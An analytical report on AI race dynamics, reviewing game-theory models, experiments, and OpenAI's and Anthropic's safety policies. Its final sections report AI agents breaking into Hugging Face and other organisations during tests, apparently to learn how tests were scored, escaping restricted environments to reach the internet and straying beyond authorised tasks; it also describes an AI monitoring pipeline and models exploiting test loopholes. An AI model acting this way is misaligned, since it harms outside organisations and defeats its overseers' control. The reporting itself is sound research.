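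Over 18 months, research capacity grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83. If the laboratory halves its research share to 25 per cent, x₀/x is 2 and its square root is 1.41. The right-hand side becomes 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59, and capacity takes 22.1 months to grow by that factor. So halving research delays arrival by only about four months, because the laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. The laboratory would have to cut research almost to nothing to cause a long delay.

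Competition can discourage a laboratory from slowing down even if a catastrophe would destroy it too. In Gan's calibration, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 per cent of what the laboratory stands to gain: 0.25 from getting the money sooner and 2.5 from better odds of winning the commercial prize. Waiting a month would make all three laboratories safer, but each counts only its own third of that benefit. It therefore waits only if the combined benefit is at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule, all three slow down together and their odds of winning don't change, so another month is worthwhile if it benefits each by more than 0.25 per cent.

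| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

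The figures in the first row for three laboratories are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. With 25 per cent instead, a common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, but the reduction is much smaller. No one has measured how much a head start helps a company win this prize. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research and then worked out how strong the contest had to be to make them do so, so the model is not evidence that real laboratories race that hard.

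Gan also assumed the benefit of waiting, setting the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, a target also taken from the AI Futures Project. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, a slower laboratory would only spend longer with dangerous models, and even the common rule would not slow it down. In the model, laboratories also ignore revenue from customers during the takeoff period, which leaves out much of what investors care about. The direction of the result is more credible than a specific figure such as 69 months.

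### Pledges, open research and audits

If one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 per cent, the other two, still unrestricted, slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. A pledge by all three would not hold without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again.

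Publishing research would work much better in an ideal form. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own work added. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Open-weight releases by companies such as DeepSeek fall well short of this ideal, because a company publishes a model only after training it and can keep the methods for the next one to itself. Gan points out that foreign rivals can read whatever domestic laboratories publish.

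Gan is sceptical of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised safety controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on speed. Gan models the accord's best effects by raising each laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent. The laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. A common rule with the same safety share would reduce it to about 4 per cent.

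This response is probably exaggerated. A laboratory that puts 25 per cent into safety and 75 per cent into research has nothing left for its customers, and no real company could keep that up for long. If companies have to protect their revenue, some of the extra safety work would replace capability research, so audits could reduce the risk by more than the 21 percentage points Gan finds.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

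*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter the race, each shifts resources towards speed, and the chance that AGI ends in disaster rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though the winner can expect to lose more than it gains from AGI.

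A simple example shows how this can be rational. Suppose five companies are racing to build AGI, which is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well but has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which every company loses 80. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 80 = −8. A company that drops out still suffers if another company causes the disaster, so its expected payoff is −48. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of winning, which adds 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8 and raises its expected payoff to −40. The expected loss from a disaster is 48 either way, so it doesn't affect the decision. Dziuda said in a Harris School of Public Policy account of the research (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

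This would explain why some chief executives warn that AI could be catastrophic while building it as fast as they can, and why they might sincerely ask for regulation. It does not show that they are sincere, because a company could also want rules that keep new competitors out.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about voluntary restraint. They find that a company that credibly commits to a slower, safer pace can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, near the racing equilibrium, rivals respond by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. The two results are compatible, but neither shows how a real company's competitors would respond.

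### When danger restrains the racers

In all these models a disaster hurts the racers too, so a large enough danger should make them careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when it does. Two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a slower rate g. Whenever the leading AI model is above the threshold, there is some risk per unit of time (a hazard) of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

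Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard above the threshold. Profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 if both firms keep pace with safety, and at 1 if both race. Racing adds 0.5 to growth, so if the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race and cannot sustain restraint.

If a firm's rival will race whatever happens, the firm gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in growth by keeping pace with safety, and the rival's progress hurts it either way. When the hazard is above 1, the firm still gains by slowing down for a while, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

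In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race is hardest to stop when the danger is low, or when firms believe it is. They also assume that firms count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else, so firms will accept dangers that the public would not. Even when the danger is high, the leader prefers to keep racing if capability is already far above the safety threshold when firms consider slowing down, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

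Restraint also depends on how soon each firm can see the other's new models. If a firm can hide a new model for some time, it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. At intermediate hazards, restraint may survive only if this delay is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper in which stopping is permanent, also relies on transparency and on each firm's trust that the other is rational.

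This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but their teams choose once and cannot respond to one another, so they can use information only to decide when to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to catch a rival that breaks an understanding. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that Emery-Xu and two colleagues found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Because real laboratories act repeatedly and can retaliate, the case for transparency looks stronger than the case for secrecy.

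### Cheaper compute and uneven help

A government that subsidises data centres to win a race makes compute cheaper, and developers can spend the saving on performance or on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that the effect on safety depends on how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves, which they call θ. For identical developers, the effect reverses at θ = 1 if safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute used for them.

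If every developer doubles its spending on both, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^((1 − θ)/2). They rise by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier AI, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

A modest subsidy to only one developer can lower safety because it intensifies the contest, whereas a very large one raises safety because the favoured developer can take precautions and still win easily. Helping the developer that fears disaster more can also reduce safety, since its rival may cut corners to keep up. This weakens the common argument that the most responsible company, or country, should be ahead. Jensen and colleagues tested these patterns on many sets of numbers but did not prove them, so exceptions are possible.

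### When a race does not reduce safety

A developer has no reason to cut safety if its customers insist on it. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe as well as capable. Much of frontier AI is similar. A bank does not want an AI agent that leaks its data, so a developer that prevents leaks will win business. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hit other people. Competition could therefore raise spending on reliability while reducing spending on catastrophic risks, and the change would not show in a company's total safety budget.

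The argument also weakens when the danger falls mainly on whoever is careless. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions biological weapons, which can infect the people who use them. Some researchers think this helps explain why states have rarely used them.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) includes a model in which successful strategies spread. Careless development moves a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 but raises that player's risk of a setback. Always developing carelessly works best if that risk can reach only 10 per cent, but if it can reach 90 per cent, the best strategy is to start safely and then copy the opponent. People who played the game followed this pattern less closely.

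Law can shift some of the risk onto careless developers. In Gan's model, making each laboratory bear all the risk its own research adds, without changing the prize, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 33 per cent. Liability rules and the AI Act's fines shift risk in this way, though the EU has dropped its AI liability proposal. Neither can make developers bear all of it, because no company could pay for a catastrophe large enough to destroy it.

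A large lead can also protect safety. In the public-information case of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes no risk once its lead is at least e. The lead has to be over every close rival, however, and an American lead over China gives OpenAI no lead over Anthropic or Google. This weakens the case that supporters of export controls could make from the model, that a larger American lead would make AI safer. Jensen and colleagues add that their result assumes a fixed prize. If better models bring in more money even without a competitor, a company far ahead still has a reason to hurry.

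### Companies or countries?

Most of these models describe companies. Gan models laboratories competing for a commercial prize, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh, model firms seeking profit. Jensen and colleagues model developers in general, with a government or supplier that can change the price of compute. Armstrong and colleagues refer only to "teams", which could be companies or countries. Among these models, only Tan's *The Suicide Region* explicitly makes the United States and China the players. Much as in the example with five companies, Tan finds that a ruin both sides would share does not affect either side's decision, and that the race stops only if each has to count the ruin as its own loss.

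Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China, but governments differ from companies. A government may care more about denying its rival victory than about winning, which corresponds to high enmity (e) in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. They leave out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to the other side's success. However, two countries are fewer competitors than five companies, which usually means less pressure to cut safety.

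Rivalry between states may matter most as an obstacle to a common rule for companies. The US government could impose one on American laboratories, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. Gan's rule would delay American companies by 51 months. According to recent estimates, the best Chinese models are only about four to seven months behind, so Chinese companies that kept going could overtake the American ones long before the delay ended. Even the 12-month version of the delay is longer than China's lag. An American rule of this kind would therefore need China's agreement, unless Chinese developers depend so heavily on copying American models that they would have to slow down too.

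## Do people take more risk in experiments and games that imitate an AI race?

Formal models describe what developers would do if they correctly calculated what was best for them. People often don't, so researchers have also watched players choose between speed and safety. The players include paid volunteers, AI specialists at workshops, and language models playing governments and companies. Many took risks, but none of the researchers compared a race with the same situation without a rival. The results can therefore show how players behave during a race, but not how much of their risk-taking the race causes.

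### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the most tightly controlled of these studies. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research, and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round, without knowing what the rival was choosing. As in the researchers' formal model, Unsafe moved the player forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1. It also immediately earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds.

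The player who got further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The loser faced no risk and kept the points from each round.

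These rules give the following average earnings, in points, for a nine-round race in which neither player ever changes course.

| Player's choice and rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

In the 10 per cent version, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. In the 60 and 90 per cent versions, two players who stay Safe earn far more than two who stay Unsafe, but a player who expects the rival to choose Unsafe still earns more by doing the same. Mutual safety is also fragile, because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who makes none. In the 60 per cent version, that move raises a player's average earnings from 59 points to 103.

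Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both versions. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had asked each player to pick one of six gambles, from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Players' choice of gamble did not predict how they behaved in the race. But the largest prize in these gambles was worth only £1.40, so they may be a poor guide to how someone would treat a serious danger.

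Players did choose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent version, about 64 per cent of the time. But the researchers added this version after seeing their first results, and recruited its players later. South Africans made up 69 per cent of these players, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the versions is not statistically significant.

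### Copying the rival, and falling behind

After both hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In the fullest regression, among players whose own last move was Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

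The evidence is much weaker for a second pattern, which is the basis for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. In one regression, being ahead is associated with less Unsafe play (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without a control for each player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). Both coefficients apply only when both players have just chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates imply that being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

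The rules of the game could explain this pattern more simply than fear of falling behind, which is the researchers' interpretation. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is too far behind to catch up can choose Unsafe and collect the extra points without risk. A real company that is behind can still face lawsuits, lose customers or cause a disaster if it releases a carelessly built model.

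Both patterns are exploratory, meaning that the researchers chose what to look for after seeing some of the results. This is a normal way to find new ideas, but it makes chance findings more likely. If there is no real effect, a single test has a 5 per cent chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, and 20 independent tests have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one. The p-value of 0.048 for being ahead is therefore very weak evidence. The result for copying (p = 0.002) would be much less likely to arise by chance.

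Copying also looks weaker in the type of regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. In that regression, the odds that a player chooses Unsafe are only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, and the result narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han say that their central findings are exploratory and do not establish causes. A new experiment with a preregistered hypothesis about copying would be more informative than any further analysis of these data.

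### Role-playing the race to AGI

Role-playing games are less controlled but have a more realistic setting. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams act as the United States, China and large technology companies. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted about four and a half hours on average. Most had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as AI companies, think tanks and university courses. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

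In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, some of which it can keep secret. The teams work toward "radically transformative AI", roughly the game's equivalent of AGI. Companies nearly always began to race once all research was public. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it in their own research.

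Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few sessions, and usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. In "quite a few games", the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first, and in a few sessions somebody used nuclear weapons. No team that was ready to deploy transformative AI chose to wait because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every session. Some players paused earlier, before reaching AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

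Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the outcomes only in these phrases and do not count how many sessions ended well or badly. Three facilitators compared their recollections, helped by written records of 17 of the 43 sessions. They had also helped design the game, which is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and they acknowledge that they may have steered the story.

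The game's rules explain much of what happened. The designers gave each team its own conditions for victory, made technical progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and set up the game so that companies would get ahead of any government that did not act early. Governments therefore fall behind partly by design. The facilitator decides whether most political actions succeed. A dice roll usually determines whether the final AI is safe, even if everyone has kept to an agreement. A workshop also has to finish on time, so a team that waits may never get another turn.

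The results also depend on who played. The players came mostly from Europe and North America, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Teams playing China tended to take safety seriously and behaved more consistently than those playing the United States, but this mainly shows how Western players imagine China.

Still, these well-informed people rarely kept an agreement or waited at the end, even though they had no money at stake. Concern about AI safety did not prevent them from racing once they had a role and a goal. But the sessions cannot separate the effect of competitive pressure from the wish to play the game well.

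### Language models in place of people

Language models allow researchers to run such games many times at little cost. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) used them to simulate 13 actors affected by the American chip controls of October 2022, including the American and Chinese governments, American chipmakers, Chinese AI laboratories and Taiwan. Each actor's description was based on public records and included its past actions, its aims and the concessions it would refuse to make.

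The simulated actors first argued about the controls for ten rounds, and almost nobody changed position. Companies on both sides wanted looser controls, whereas the American political actors wanted broader ones. The researchers then let the actors propose joint projects. Over six rounds, the actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese member. One group of coalitions planned chip factories and secure supplies among the United States and its partners, and the other planned Chinese investment funds and shared AI models.

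This apparent split into two hostile blocs depended on the instructions. When Le and colleagues told each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions crossed the US–China line. The proposed deals included a class of weaker chips that both sides could verify, but not the most advanced chips, and offered market access in return for an end to retaliation. The researchers call the contrast "a property of the instruction rather than an emergent finding". Elsewhere they conclude that the actors simply prefer their own bloc, which is a stronger claim than the test can support.

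The two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, were also trained on text written after 2022, so their output may have repeated what journalists and analysts wrote about the real split over chips. The researchers supplied some of this outlook by basing the actors' descriptions partly on *AI 2027*, a scenario about a US–China race. The real US and Chinese governments have since bargained with each other, which the simulated ones avoided. For example, Beijing suspended its ban on mineral exports during a trade truce.

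A more general reason for caution is that a language model can produce a plausible race without understanding it. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the Safe or Unsafe game. The models often recalled the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs. Changing only the labels for the two choices could change what a model did later. Pham and colleagues recommend testing for these problems before calling a simulation strategic or human-like.

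### From players to governments and companies

Players' tendency to copy their rivals is the result most likely to carry over to real developers. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people also respond in kind in experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Copying can encourage caution as well as risk-taking. But the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment saw their rival's choice after every round. A real laboratory sees when a rival releases a model but usually learns much less about how well the rival tested it. It might therefore try to match the rival's speed by cutting its own tests, even if the rival had cut none.

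Players in the experiment received a fixed £2 and a bonus of up to £5, so a reckless choice cost them very little. A chief executive has far more to lose and must answer to investors and regulators, but also has more to gain, so it is unclear whether real stakes would make people more careful or less. Companies and governments also make decisions through committees, lawyers and elections, which can restrain a rash leader but can also delay a response to danger.

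Another limitation is that the human experiment had only two players, which makes it closer to the contest between the United States and China than to the one among American laboratories. Formal models usually predict more danger with more competitors. Pham and colleagues tried races with three to five language models and found no consistent effect of group size, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because some of the language models followed the game poorly.

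Shared harm matters more, because the worst fears about an AI race are of disasters that would hurt everyone. In the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so it resembles a failed product more than a catastrophe. People might be more careful if their choices could injure others. They might also take more risks if others would bear most of the harm, or if they expected a rival to cause the disaster anyway. The experiment doesn't test which of these would happen, and they would call for different policies.

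Finally, the paired players could not talk to each other or sign an agreement. The teams in Intelligence Rising could do both, but they had only an afternoon or so to build trust. Governments can negotiate for years, send inspectors and link AI to trade or other disputes. They also have old grievances, and a broken promise can harm them far more than losing a game harms a player.

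## Have AI developers cut safety work to keep up with rivals?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies make some precautions depend on what competitors do, which supports the fear that competition weakens safety. But in 2026 both companies also halted some of their most advanced work after their models broke into other organisations' computers, which counts against that fear. Neither the policies nor the pauses show how much safety work the companies do, and the companies mostly keep that information private.

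### What developers disclose

No leading developer regularly publishes how many people work on safety, how much compute safety research uses or how long it spends testing each model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety work has shrunk or has grown more slowly than everything else. If a company doubled its compute for safety research from 5 units to 10 while its total compute rose from 50 to 200, it could truthfully report a record investment in safety even though safety's share had fallen from 10 to 5 per cent.

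In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of superintelligence 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about OpenAI's focus on products rather than competition with China. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he was describing events he had seen himself.

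OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives another figure of 20 per cent. It reports that monitoring the company's models uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored, so monitoring's share of OpenAI's total compute is smaller. If monitored inference took up a quarter of the total, monitoring would take up about 5 per cent.

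There is some evidence that OpenAI has cut safety testing time. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported that testers once had several months but now had days. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and the competitors it named (Meta, Google and xAI) were all American.

Spending fewer days on testing does not necessarily mean running fewer tests. OpenAI now runs automated tests on every model its safety policy covers, and adds slower "deep dives" by experts when it thinks they are necessary. But testers find some dangerous abilities only after weeks of trying, and testing has become harder. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. The same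 number of days of testing may therefore give less assurance than it did two years ago.

In October 2024, Anthropic also relaxed its testing schedule, requiring a comprehensive reassessment of a model after six months of accumulated improvements instead of three. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That explanation is plausible and unrelated to competition, but a company trying to keep up with rivals would also have reason to test less often.

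AI developers have at least published more safety promises. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Most such measures are voluntary.

### Ratings, and developers outside the United States

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, grades companies on their safety practices. In December 2025, its AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Of the three Chinese companies in the index, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D−. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes little will do badly. Nationality is a poor guide to a company's grade, since xAI and Meta, both American, scored about the same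 as the Chinese companies.

Direct tests have found a wider gap. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tried a common trick for getting round safeguards on several models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre is not neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. The tested models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the Chinese models of late 2026.

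Chinese developers have made promises much like those of their American competitors. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments on testing and transparency. DeepSeek published a safety assessment of R1 in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model.

Weak safeguards are not evidence that a company cut safety work, since it may never have done more. Chinese developers may have done less from the start because they have less compute to spare and Chinese rules have directed much of their effort towards blocking forbidden content. Competition could still be part of the reason, because a developer that is short of chips and trying to catch up gives up more progress for each chip it assigns to safety research.

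There is even less evidence about European developers. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, but the AI Safety Index did not rate the company, and outsiders have little independent evidence of whether it follows the code.

### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, such as the risk that somebody makes a biological weapon, while "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

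Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

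OpenAI argues that its precautions can do less good when a competitor is careless. Suppose its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 60. A determined attacker will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's extra strictness mostly inconveniences honest biologists. OpenAI could then loosen its safeguards, as long as they still stopped more than 60. But if its model were cheaper, more capable or easier to get than the rival's, loosening them that far would help attackers, and OpenAI's own conditions should prevent it.

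These limits make the clause more defensible than the short version in OpenAI's announcement, which said "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who criticized this line. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. It also measures itself against the other developer, so the less careful that developer is, the more OpenAI may relax its own requirements.

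Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards on each dangerous model are sufficient. One factor it weighs is "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have already released. The framework's conditions on announcements and stronger safeguards do not apply to this ordinary judgment. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's release look acceptable without anyone outside the company knowing.

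The clause may not have changed anything yet. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, and its August account of its safeguards describes only stricter requirements. Rivals were also not the reason for everything OpenAI relaxed in 2025. That year it stopped treating persuasion as a danger the framework covers because, it said, the problem needs solutions across society.

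### Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if safety procedures cannot keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, explains that the pledge covered both development and release. Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

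The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the pledge because of what it expected competitors to do.

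The new policy replaces the general pledge with narrower ones.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if necessary |
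| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing specific |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out, and it describes the situation people usually mean by a race. Anthropic could still pause without a lead, since it clarified in April that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the other rows do not cover. But it is no longer obliged to pause.

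The promise to delay also takes effect very late, once a model is "highly capable". A model meets that definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. A model could help somebody build a weapon long before then, and for that risk Anthropic relies on a set of protections called ASL-3, which it promises to maintain whatever its competitors do.

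Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is weaker than what the company thinks the whole industry should adopt. For models that could help a well-funded group invent new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly at level SL4, a RAND standard meant to stop most operations by the strongest state hackers. It promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. Since May 2025, ASL-3 has not covered sophisticated insiders or employees under the control of a foreign state. Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before first applying it to a new model, arguing that very few employees could steal a model anyway.

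Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Companies have rarely admitted so openly that competition may lead them to build dangerous models with less protection than they believe the models need.

How much the public lost from the February change depends on whether Anthropic would otherwise have kept its pledge. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned that it might do so if others did not follow. If it would have abandoned the pledge as soon as it became hard to keep, the public only learned this sooner. Anthropic has also taken on new duties, including regular risk reports and outside reviews of some of them. These make it easier to see when the company takes risks, but they do not prevent it from doing so.

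### Is the rival Chinese?

Neither company's clause mentions China or any other country. OpenAI's refers to "another frontier AI model developer" and Anthropic's to competitors. Anthropic's policy treats foreign states mainly as possible backers of hackers who might steal its models, but also as regulators that Anthropic wants to harmonise their rules so that standards don't fall.

The wording makes American companies the most important competitors for Anthropic. Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it no longer has a significant lead, and its closest rivals are OpenAI and Google. Even if every Chinese laboratory closed, Anthropic could still say that it had no lead.

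Chinese developers matter more under OpenAI's clause, because it can apply when another developer is careless, even if that developer is not close to the frontier. Developers of open-weight models fit this description well, since anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If a Chinese model, or an American one from a company such as Meta, reached the High level some months after OpenAI's, OpenAI could have grounds to relax its own safeguards.

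### The accidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI had relied on isolating its agents from the internet, and says it had not extended its monitoring to every training run and test that used tools.

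OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then checked each type of work before allowing it again. On 7 August it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned training run on hold and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

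In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If an investigator finds a probable breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI developed Astra faster than it updated its safety rules for the model. In 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and the company began to release the model two days later.

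Later that month, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that since July OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

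OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites the model as one the company held back to meet its safety standards, and acknowledges that the company's new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

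In July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. In August it said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' cyber abilities.

### Does restraint come only after accidents?

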